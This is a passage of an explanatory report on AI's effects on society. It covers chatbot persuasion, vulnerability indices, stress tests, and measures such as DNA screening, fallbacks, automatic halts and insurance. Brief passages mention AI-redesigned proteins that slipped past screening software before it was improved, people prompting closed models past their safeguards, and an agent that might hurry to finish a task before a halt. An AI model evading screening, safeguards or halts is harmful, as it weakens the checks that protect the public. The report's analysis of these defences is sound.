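When three AI assistants rely on the same source, their agreement cuts the chance of error only from 20 percent to about 14 percent. Checking with someone who learned the facts another way would be more useful. Representative Tulsi Gabbard did this during Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert by contacting the National Guard, and she told the public the alert was false a minute before the emergency agency did.

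### The case that the fears are exaggerated

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that people worry too much about AI making misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. The internet already holds far more false stories than most people want to read, so adding more may change little. Later evidence supports them on personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point to its persuasive effect.

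Elections have been the main test of the wider argument. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted from AI did not happen, and that traditional influences mattered more. Experiments around elections have found effects, but not enormous ones. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) describes a study of 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, with similar experiments in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American conversations moved people by "a couple of percentage points", less than many people feared but more than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Such a warning may offer some protection, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect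 against AI political persuasion* (2026) found.

The biggest reason for doubt is that a campaign's chatbot may reach few voters. Researchers pay people to take part, while a campaign has to find voters who want to discuss tax policy with a chatbot. If a conversation moves each person's opinion by 10 points but only one voter in a hundred has one, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. In 2025, 7 percent of people who read news online used AI assistants to get news, and 15 percent of those under 25 did.

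This is a good case against panic, but the 2024 elections can't settle the question. AI has improved a lot since then, and an effect of half a point would be very hard to find among everything else that influences a vote. Simon himself said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* that the 2023 paper was not meant to dismiss every concern.

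### Do findings from elections apply to emergencies?

Findings about persuasion in elections apply only partly to emergencies, because the main limit on election persuasion, the difficulty of reaching people, may be much weaker there. Few people want a long talk about tax policy, but almost everyone wants to know whether a missile is coming, and people in Hawaii went looking for information after the false missile alert. Voters also have months to hear the other side and often have firm loyalties. Someone who hears that the water is poisoned may have no earlier opinion and only a few minutes to decide.

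A falsehood usually has to sway many voters to change an election result, but it can make an emergency worse even if only a small minority believe it. If a fake evacuation order convinces 2 percent of a city of a million, 20,000 people may set off on roads that ambulances need.

The direct evidence is limited, and not all of it suggests greater danger. *The Effect of Risk Communication on Public Behavior to Non-Conventional Terrorism*, a randomised trial, found that a false rumour on social media did not make people feel more threatened. The post came from a stranger and used exaggerated language, so participants may have recognised it as false. They might have believed a calmer message from a relative.

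There is also evidence that AI can help after a crisis. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested AI conversations with people who already held conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Talking with a model that argued against those views reduced belief by about 7 points more than talking with a model about something unrelated, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of facts.

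Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it. The conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation of the shooting, perhaps because there was no clear one yet. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked with the model were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden, but the Kirk experiment had no significant effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

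These experiments are the closest evidence on AI persuasion in a real emergency, but they began three and six days after the events. In Hawaii, only 38 minutes passed between the false alert and its correction.

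## Can a society's vulnerability to AI failure be measured?

Shared suppliers, lost skills, slow officials and jammed phone lines can all make an AI failure worse, but no instrument measures their combined effect. To judge whether its country is becoming more vulnerable, a government has to pick things it can count, such as hospital beds or the share of computers with the latest security fixes, and infer the rest. Each of these measures is called an indicator, and a formula that combines several indicators produces an index. Disaster agencies have long used indices to compare countries' risks from floods, wars and epidemics, and in 2025 researchers adapted the method to AI.

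### How to build an index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a widely used manual, sets out ten steps for building an index. The table applies the main ones to a hypothetical index of how well hospitals would cope if their AI triage model failed.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Define the concept | How well hospitals would treat emergency patients in the first two days without the model |
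| Choose indicators | Nurses per patient, and the share of hospitals with a written fallback plan |
| Gather data and fill the gaps | 150 of 200 hospitals reply, and an analyst estimates figures for the rest |
| Put the figures on one scale | Both indicators become scores from 0 to 10 |
| Weight and combine | The plan counts for a third of the total and the nurses for two-thirds |
| Vary the choices | The analyst repeats the calculation with other weights to see whether the ranking changes |

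Many indicators are proxies for something nobody has measured. The OECD gives the example of using the number of employees who have access to a computer when nobody knows how many use one. A written fallback plan is also a proxy for preparedness, since a hospital can have a plan that its staff have never read.

A common way to put figures on one scale is

Score = 10 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

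If countries range from 0.5 to 8.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, a country with 2.5 beds scores 2.5. If a country with 12.5 beds then joins the index, the first country's score drops to 1.7, even though it still has 2.5 beds per 1,000 people.

The indicator weights are harder to defend. OECD statisticians call them value judgements whichever method produces them, and warn that equal weights may hide that nobody knows which indicators matter most. Some statisticians would therefore list the indicators without calculating a total. Others want a total because journalists and ministers pay attention to it.

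### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but the harm a model does also depends on the society that uses it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for assessing that society, grouped into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. It gives example indicators for two kinds of attack that AI might make easier.

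| | Cyber attacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Use of the internet and online banking, number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds, infant mortality, crowding, extremist groups, access to weapons materials |
| **Coping capacity** | Incident response teams, number of security professionals, how widely organisations install fixes | Emergency plans, disease surveillance, stockpiles of medicines, training for ambulance crews and doctors |
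| **Adaptive capacity** | Training of future security staff, security standards, AI tools for defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term planning, protection of the health system |

Vulnerability to either kind of attack also includes national income, the competence of the state, and democracy and peace.

The vulnerability pillar is broader than the UN's definition of vulnerability. In the UN's terms, internet use is closer to exposure, while extremist groups and the number of attacks are part of the hazard. A country could therefore score as more vulnerable in a year when criminals attacked it more often, even if its defences had improved.

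Both examples concern misuse. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but thought the necessary definitions were still underdeveloped. They left over-reliance on AI, loss of skills and AI failures in financial markets to later work. So the framework does not yet cover a faulty triage model or a failed data centre, although some of its indicators, such as incident response teams, would matter in those cases too.

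### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data. Some of the results point in opposite directions.

| Subject | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 5th in the world for capacity in the Global Health Security Index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Cyber security | Top tier of the International Telecommunication Union's index | 15 percent of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |
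| Biological threats | 2nd in the world for disease surveillance and reporting | No duty on sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders |
| Training | Full marks for the number of epidemiologists | Only two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had trained for chemical or biological incidents in the past year |

They concluded that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening and training for chemical and biological threats, and its government security practices. They also suggested strengthening the cyber security workforce, but their evidence is again the share of government bodies that meet the requirements, which is a poor measure of how many skilled people the country has.

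Some of the proxies are weak. The number of open-source developers on the website GitHub, 1.8 million, is a proxy for the number of security professionals, though most programmers do other work. About 30 percent of Australian businesses reported a cyber incident, against an OECD average of about 20 percent, but Australian companies could be better at noticing attacks. For another entry, the AI model Claude graded how well Australia's plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents matched a NATO standard, and gave it a B minus. If every country used the same model to grade its plans, the model's mistakes could affect all the grades.

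Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score because the trial was exploratory and they had no baseline. They had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected the same data for other countries, so a score of 6 out of 10 would have meant very little. They could still identify the missing DNA screening, and a minister can act on that finding more easily than on a total score.

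### From countries to companies

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) reverses the framework and examines how a company that supplies AI agents makes society more or less resilient. A company that sells agents to hospitals increases the number of people a failure can affect, but it can also give the hospitals a way to stop an agent that goes wrong.

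The researchers chose 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, four for coping capacity and eight for adaptive capacity. Most came from risk-management advice by the University of California, Berkeley. They then tried the indicators on Microsoft, partly because it publishes unusually detailed documents about its AI. They searched 21 documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 relevant passages.

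| Pillar | What the documents describe | What is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Plans for wide use of increasingly independent "digital workers", with some limits on their use | Many of the riskiest uses lead to an internal notification and review rather than a ban |
| Coping capacity | Detailed records of what agents do, and human approval for some actions | No commitment to an emergency shutdown or to compensate people whom agents harm |
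| Adaptive capacity | Identity checks for agents, tests of their abilities, and security products | Little public reporting of incidents, and no ban on deploying models in the highest risk class |

Simons and colleagues found that Microsoft's coverage was best where resilience also helped sell its products, and weaker where a firm commitment could cost it money. They can't say whether this is true of other companies.

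The number of passages on a subject was a poor guide to the strength of the commitment. Risk thresholds had the most passages, with 25, yet Microsoft's thresholds do not rule out deploying a model in the highest risk class. Error correction had 15, but "remediation" usually meant fixing computers, not helping people who had been harmed. Scoring by the number of passages would have raised Microsoft's score on both subjects.

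The study measures what Microsoft discloses rather than what it does, so a company could improve its result by publishing more. Simons and colleagues also have not checked whether two people would classify the same passages in the same way, and one of their findings suggests that they might not. Simons and colleagues write that the documents do not discuss rapid intervention, but their table of evidence includes a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky actions by agents.

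### How weights change a ranking

Suppose two countries are scored from 0 to 10 on each pillar, where higher is always better. Country A is not very vulnerable but copes badly, while country B is more vulnerable but copes well.

| | Low vulnerability | Coping | Adaptation | Total with equal weights | Total with half the weight on vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
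| **Country B** | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.33 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, B leads. If vulnerability counts for half and the other two pillars for a quarter each, A leads. In general, if vulnerability has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, the totals are

Country A: 5 + 3w

Country B: 7 − 2w

The two countries tie when w is 40 percent. No fact about either country determines whether w should be higher or lower, and the best weight probably depends on the failure. Coping capacity matters a great deal in an outage that lasts weeks, but much less in one that does most of its damage within seconds.

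Averaging also lets high scores in some areas hide a very low score in another. A third country with scores of 10, 0 and 10 would average 6.67 and beat both A and B, even though it could not cope at all. One remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. B then leads A by 6.21 to 5.77, and the third country scores zero. But the weights still matter. If vulnerability counts for half, A leads again, by 6.26 to 5.89.

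Some rankings are more stable. The INFORM Risk Index, a joint project of the European Commission and humanitarian agencies, uses 74 indicators to sort 191 countries into five classes by their risk of a humanitarian crisis. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, recalculated the index 5,000 times with different weights and methods. Only 17 countries, or 9 percent, ended up in a different class.

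This is good evidence that an index can be stable, but the weights on its three main parts varied only between about 25 and 41 percent, so the test would not have included the 50 percent weight that puts A ahead of B. A country can also move many places in a ranking without changing class. An index of vulnerability to AI failure would probably be less stable because data are scarcer. INFORM had data for about 90 percent of its entries, while the Australian trial had trouble finding data for one rich country.

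### Would the score mean anything?

A stable index can still measure the wrong thing if its pillars overlap. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity may overlap in theirs. They considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond at all, but decided this would be too hard to measure. In their Australian trial, the same full score for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping and adaptive capacity. They did not calculate a total, which would have counted that score twice.

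In the INFORM index, the vulnerability and lack of coping capacity pillars have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek also found that social and economic vulnerability was more closely correlated with lack of coping capacity (0.90) than with the vulnerability pillar it belongs to (0.81). Poverty is a likely reason, since poor countries tend to do badly on both. If two of the three equally weighted pillars mostly reflect national wealth, wealth has about two-thirds of the influence on the total score.

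Gandhi and colleagues use high national income as an indicator of low vulnerability. This makes sense for an epidemic but is doubtful for an AI outage. Poverty usually makes an earthquake's damage worse, but a rich country may have handed more of its essential services to AI and have fewer people left who can run them by hand, so counting income as protection could push the score in the wrong direction.

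National averages can also hide local weak points. Suppose one country has 90 water companies that score 9 for security and ten that score 1, while in a second country all 100 score 7. The first country has the higher average, 8.2, but an attacker who looks for the weakest company will find the second country harder to hurt. Australia's top-tier rating and its government's 15 percent compliance show how much a national rating can differ from local practice. INFORM has a separate method for comparing places within a country or region, and an AI index would need a similar one for hospitals, banks and water companies.

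The most serious gap in the data may be the lack of information on how organisations depend on one another. Gandhi and colleagues mention that Australia relies heavily on foreign technology, and that CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost the country more than A$1 billion. But none of their indicators measures how many services share a supplier. Two countries could have identical scores even if ten vital services used ten different suppliers in one country and a single supplier in the other. In the earlier ten-services example, sharing a single supplier made the expected harm about nine times as high.

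Surveys can fill part of the gap. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of AI in British finance by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another regulator. But a bank may know its own suppliers without knowing whose model or data centre those suppliers use. To find out, a regulator would have to follow each chain of contracts to the end, and companies may consider that information secret.

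The final difficulty is that there have been no AI disasters to check the scores against. If one failure struck two similar countries, a worthless index would still have a 50 percent chance of giving the worse score to the country that suffered more. It would get five such pairs right in a row about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), so researchers would need at least five before they could reasonably rule out luck. Plausible indicators are no substitute for this test. Pandemic preparedness scores looked plausible before COVID-19 but turned out to have no meaningful link with infections.

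Researchers could partly test these measures against ordinary outages. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached many countries on the same day, so they could check whether countries with better cyber security scores recovered faster. Simons and colleagues suggest a similar check of whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Either test would be more informative about outages and small accidents than about loss of control.

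### Testing the fallback directly

A health ministry can test how a hospital would cope without an AI model by running an exercise in which staff work without it, rather than inferring the answer from bed numbers and documents. This avoids having to decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the result comes in units that people understand, such as an extra 40 minutes' wait for each patient. An exercise can also expose weaknesses that would not appear in any public data. In a simulator, for example, airline pilots could still fly by hand but struggled to keep track of their position.

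The two methods can produce very different results, as they did for Britain's pandemic preparedness, though this case applies to AI only by analogy. In October 2016, about 950 people from government, the health service and local agencies spent three days rehearsing the response to a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and that care homes and other social care would struggle. Three years later, the Global Health Security Index ranked Britain second in the world. In the first year of COVID-19, Britain had one of the highest death rates in western Europe, which fits the exercise's findings much better than the ranking.

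Cygnus also shows the limits of exercises. It was about influenza, so it did not test whether Britain could trace the contacts of millions of people or manage a long lockdown. Similarly, Hawaii's missile drills never covered a false alert. Even when an exercise finds a weakness, it may not be fixed. Britain had not implemented all the lessons from Cygnus when the pandemic began.

Financial regulators are planning tests that involve AI. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering one. By late November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank planned to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep services going through a disruption. It was also preparing an exercise on how the authorities would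 coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once.

Testing firms together matters because firms that rely on the same help may each pass when tested alone. In the earlier example of ten hospitals with a few empty beds each, every hospital would pass if tested alone, because the other nine could take its patients. Only a test that closed two at once would reveal the shortage.

Exercises are expensive, so a ministry can usually test only a sample. If it picks 20 of 200 hospitals at random and all 20 manage without their AI model, 26 of the others could still fail, because a sample of 20 would miss all 26 about 5 percent of the time. The result is also too optimistic if hospitals know the date in advance and bring in extra staff, or if only well-prepared hospitals volunteer. A surprise test is more realistic, but switching off a model while patients are waiting could hurt someone,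 which is why airlines use simulators.

An index can help a ministry decide where to test first, for example at hospitals with few nurses and no written plan. The test results can then improve the index, since how long a hospital kept working without its AI model is a much better measure of coping capacity than its number of beds.

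## Which measures reduce the damage, and how good is the evidence?

Suppose an exercise shows that a hospital can't get through a morning without its AI triage model. The health ministry could pay for more nurses, a second model, a faster way to restore the old version, or a fund for injured patients. Each measure works at a different point between the fault and the harm. The evidence for such measures ranges from fairly good to almost nonexistent, and most of it comes from outside AI.

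### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace the harm from AI along a chain:

Development → diffusion → use → initial harm → impact

A developer creates a capability, other people get access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harmful event follows, and that event has wider consequences. Refusing to build a model, or limiting who can use it, acts on the first two links and is a form of prevention. Bernardi and colleagues call action on the other three links adaptation:

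- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly.
- Defence makes it less likely that the use causes the initial harm.
- Remedy limits the consequences once the initial harm has happened.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. To avoid the attack, countries can agree to track and prosecute such groups, and can get better at spotting intruders early. To defend against it, operators can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and share information about attacks. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation, and drills for restarting the grid.

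A cyberattack that did not involve AI shows the value of the last stage. In December 2015, hackers switched off substations at three Ukrainian electricity companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Avoidance and defence had both failed, but crews drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours.

The three categories are loose. Bernardi and colleagues list research on making AI systems follow human wishes as a defence, though most people would call it prevention. They acknowledge that the same events can fit the chain in several valid ways, and they don't claim that the measures they list would work. The framework is best used as a checklist for finding gaps in a plan, such as having several defences but no remedy.

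They also describe a cycle that a society has to repeat as AI changes: identify the risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this, which is close to what disaster researchers call adaptive capacity.

The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and drink-driving laws helped, but so did changes to the car itself, such as seat belts and airbags. The example therefore supports making AI models safer as much as it supports preparing society. Road safety also had decades to improve, and society may have less time to adapt to AI.

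### Second suppliers and tested fallbacks

A second supplier mainly protects against outages. It protects less against errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. Suppose a hospital's triage model is down 1 percent of the time, or 88 hours a year, and the hospital adds a second model that is equally unreliable. If their failures are independent, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a cloud service they share, both are down together for about nine and a half hours. The hospital should therefore find out what the suppliers have in common before it pays for a second contract and trains its staff on a second system.

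A fallback that doesn't use AI avoids the shared weakness, but it needs people and practice. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya wiped out the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Staff took bookings by hand, and the company's chairman later said that shipping volume fell by only about 20 percent. Maersk was able to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, partly because one copy of a vital directory had survived by luck in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. The attack cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million in total, and keeping an offline backup is cheap by comparison.

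One service's fallback may also depend on another service. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because staff couldn't reach work by road or rail (Bengio et al., *International AI Safety Report*).

All of this evidence is by analogy. It supports the claim that staff can keep a service going manually for days if they still know how. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen at a hospital that has relied on AI for ten years.

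### Fixing software faster than attackers can break it

The evidence is more direct for AI that finds and repairs software flaws. The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested automated systems on real programs with planted flaws. The systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Bengio and colleagues describe a real-world case in which Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit an unknown flaw.

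AI has improved a lot since then. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reports an increase of more than 1,000 percent in flaws found in some critical software. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) calls the wave of serious flaws that AI systems found in the internet's core software that autumn "Black October". He works for OpenAI but was giving his own view.

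Finding a flaw doesn't protect an organisation until the repair is installed. If a team can test and install 12 repairs a month, and the number it receives rises from 10 to 110, its backlog grows by 98 a month. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that delay installing it may be in more danger than before.

Installing updates on every machine at once isn't safe either. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update was a rapid response to new attack methods, and hurried repairs may have caused some of the outages of November 2026. Sending a repair to a few machines first is slower but limits the damage if the repair is bad. The evidence is good that AI can find and write repairs cheaply, but much weaker that society ends up safer, because attackers can use the same tools.

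### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who uses AI to design a dangerous virus still has to make it, and usually needs synthetic DNA. DNA suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known hazards and check who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it withholds a material the attacker needs. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that the law should require screening at this step, where a digital design becomes a physical object.

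Companies in a voluntary consortium screen about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis orders, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). The relative cost of screening rises with volume because people have to examine the doubtful cases.

Suppose companies that handle 80 percent of orders screen them, and screening catches 97 percent of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a company at random would fail 78 percent of the time, but one who knows which companies don't screen would never fail. Screening the last 20 percent of orders therefore matters far more than their share of the market suggests. American policy covers only part of this gap. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a federal plan that makes federally funded researchers buy from companies with robust screening, but this requirement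 is unlikely to apply to terrorists.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that the DNA looked unfamiliar. Many of the designs got past existing screening software. After the software's makers improved it, it caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to still work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

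This is some of the best evidence for any resilience measure in an AI setting, because researchers attacked the defence, repaired it and tested it again. Even so, if each design has a 3 percent chance of getting through, someone who submitted ten different designs would have a 26 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97¹⁰), unless the first refusal led to an investigation.

### Automatic halts

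An automatic halt stops a system when a measurement passes a preset level, giving people time to work out what is happening. It could have stopped the OpenAI test that staff let continue after an alarm in June 2026.

Stock markets have the most experience with automatic trading halts. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent during the day, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. An earlier version of the rule stopped trading once, in 1997. Trading did not stop under the rule again until the pandemic, when it happened four times in eight trading days.

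| Date in 2020 | Trading stops (New York time) | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The market did not fall far enough on any of the four days to trigger a second-level halt. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. That may be right, but we can't know what would have happened on 16 March without the halt, and the group was judging its own industry's system.

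The main objection is that a halt can cause the panic it is meant to stop, because traders who see one coming rush to sell first. Hui Chen and colleagues derive this "magnet effect" from a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. The working group found little sign of it in March 2020. China fared worse after introducing a pause at 5 percent and a full closure at 7 percent in January 2016. On 7 January the market reached the first level, paused for 15 minutes, and hit the second within minutes of reopening, probably because the two levels were too close together. Regulators abandoned the system that night, on its fourth day.

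Software agents may not panic as traders do, though an agent that could predict a halt might hurry to finish its task. The larger difference is how much harm stopping can do. A halt in ambulance dispatch would need a fallback that takes over at once, so the market evidence applies best where delay does little harm, as with agents that test software or order office supplies.

### Insurance and compensation

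Insurance spreads the cost of a failure but doesn't change the failure itself. It can stop a temporary loss from becoming bankruptcy or hunger. Insurers can also charge less to customers who take precautions.

Insurance helps the people affected more when it pays quickly. The fund that insures Caribbean governments against earthquakes and storms pays according to the strength of the event, so nobody has to add up the damage first. After the 2010 earthquake, it paid Haiti $7.75 million in about two weeks, which covered about 0.1 percent of the country's losses of around $7.8 billion. An AI equivalent could pay a clinic automatically when its model had been down for, say, eight hours. Shared errors would be harder to cover this way, because nobody may know when they began.

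Large AI failures are also hard to insure because they hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay an average of $10 million a year whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $20 million in a year. If all the hospitals use one model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years but has a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay $1 billion.

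Few insurers can hold that much in reserve, so they limit what they cover. Parametrix estimated that insurance would pay for only 10 to 20 percent of the largest American companies' losses from CrowdStrike's update. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording to exclude claims about generative AI from ordinary liability policies. Governments can take on the worst losses, as the United States did for terrorism after 2001, though a company that expects the state to pay has less reason to be careful.

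### How much time is there to prepare?

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner used "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widely available. She argued that trying to stop a capability from spreading will usually fail eventually, and that society should use that time to prepare.

AI capabilities can be expected to spread because the cost of reproducing them falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

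A common estimate of the buffer is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed ones. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. For hacking, Epoch AI puts it at 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general benchmarks (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

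Whether that is long enough depends on the defence. Suppose half of the computers that still need a certain repair receive it every two months, or, in a slower country, every four months:

| Length of the buffer | Still unrepaired, two-month pace | Still unrepaired, four-month pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 59% |
| 6.5 months | 11% | 32% |
| 12 months | 2% | 13% |

A buffer of this length is useful for repairing software but too short for most other measures. Experts first recommended screening all DNA orders in 2006, and screening is still not universal. Training enough dispatchers to work without AI could take years. The buffer helps with slow measures only if governments begin them before the capability appears.

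The lag in benchmark scores can understate or overstate the real buffer. Developers have stronger models than they release, so the buffer may begin earlier, but defenders benefit only if the developer warns them or gives them early access. The buffer can also end early if a model leaks, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company made it available to researchers. A criminal who can use prompts to get past a closed model's safeguards doesn't need to wait.

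### Does a dollar of preparation save six?

People who argue for resilience often quote a 2019 finding by the US National Institute of Building Sciences (NIBS) that federal grants for disaster mitigation save $6 for every $1 spent. The grants had cost $27 billion over 23 years, and NIBS estimated their benefits at $160 billion. It also found that adopting modern building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent, and strengthening existing buildings saves $4.

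These benefits are mostly forecasts from models. Analysts estimate how often floods, storms and earthquakes of each strength will occur, and how much damage they would do with and without the measure. They add repairs, lost business, injuries and deaths, counting about $9.5 million for each life saved. They then convert future savings to today's money:

Benefit-cost ratio = Σ (expected loss avoided in year t ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ) ÷ cost of the measure

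The discount rate r makes later savings count for less. NIBS used about 2.2 percent and assumed that an ordinary building lasts 75 years. At that rate, saving a dollar every year for 75 years is worth $36.57 today, so a ratio of 6 means that each dollar spent prevents about 16 cents of loss a year. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the same savings give a ratio of 2.3.

A strengthened wall keeps working for decades, but a defence against AI may not. If a cyber defence saved the same 16 cents a year per dollar spent, but attackers found a way around it after three years, its benefit-cost ratio would be 0.47. It would have to last almost seven years to break even.

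The calculation also depends on the probability of the hazard. In the example of 200 hospitals with a faulty triage model, a fallback that took two days instead of ten would save 38.4 lives per faulty update. If the chance of such an update is 1 in 20 each year, the fallback is worth up to $91,000 a year to each hospital, using NIBS's value for a life. If the chance is 1 in 200, it is worth up to $9,100. Geologists and weather services can estimate such chances from long records, but nobody has similar records for AI.

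The federal emergency agency normally funds a project only if the applicant shows that it is worth the cost, so the NIBS average describes selected projects, not everything a government might try. The figures also may not apply as well to hacking, because a hacker may respond to one owner's stronger defenses by attacking a neighbor instead, which a storm doesn't do.

The NIBS figures are evidence about roofs and flood plains, so using them to predict the return on AI resilience is little better than guessing. AI resilience could still be a good investment. A software repair, for example, costs little to copy, so its benefit-cost ratio could be far above 6.

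### What experts recommend, and who pays

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts on AI resilience "uneven and largely untested" in the *International AI Safety Report*. They consider plans for responding to cyber attacks relatively mature and tools for detecting AI-generated content much less so. Their examples of resilience measures draw on precedents that did not involve AI. Their assessment seems fair, although the tests of DNA screening and automatic software repair show that at least some measures can be tested before a disaster.

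Five months later, the Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth main area of AI safety research, after assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. Its priorities include:

- faster repair of software flaws, especially in critical infrastructure
- DNA screening across the world's supply chain
- shared reporting of serious incidents
- AI tools that help defenders more than attackers
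- better public understanding of scams and fake content
- institutions that recover faster from disruption

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, which shows broad agreement about what to study but is not evidence that the measures work. The contributors did not all agree on how to rank the measures.

The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in the company OpenAI. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience together, but has not published the split. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across four programmes, including resilience. In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half of 1 percent of the pledge. Those grants may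 not yet have been paid. The resilience programme also includes research on model safety, which is largely about preventing failures, and on AI's effects on young people.

The disease programme has moved at least as quickly. It announced $100 million in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in additional funding in September. Quoting the $25 billion as money for AI resilience therefore overstates that funding by an unknown but probably large amount.

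Some other commitments also contain less cash than they appear to. Britain is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million, but in credits and access to models, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has separately promised US$1 billion for cyberdefence, which includes AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential American services, according to The Straits Times' report *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Such help may be valuable, but organisations such as hospitals can't use model credits to pay staff.

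Bengio and colleagues point out that private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, and that AI developers bear only part of the cost when their systems do harm. The benefits of resilience are also spread widely, so each organisation has a reason to spend too little. When one water company repairs its software, attackers can no longer use that company to reach its neighbours, which benefit without paying for the repair. Governments can correct some of this with tax credits, public contracts or liability for harm. Paying for tests would be a relatively cheap place to start, since the DNA study found a hole in the defences and closed most of it without an outbreak.

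## Should effort go to resilience or to prevention?

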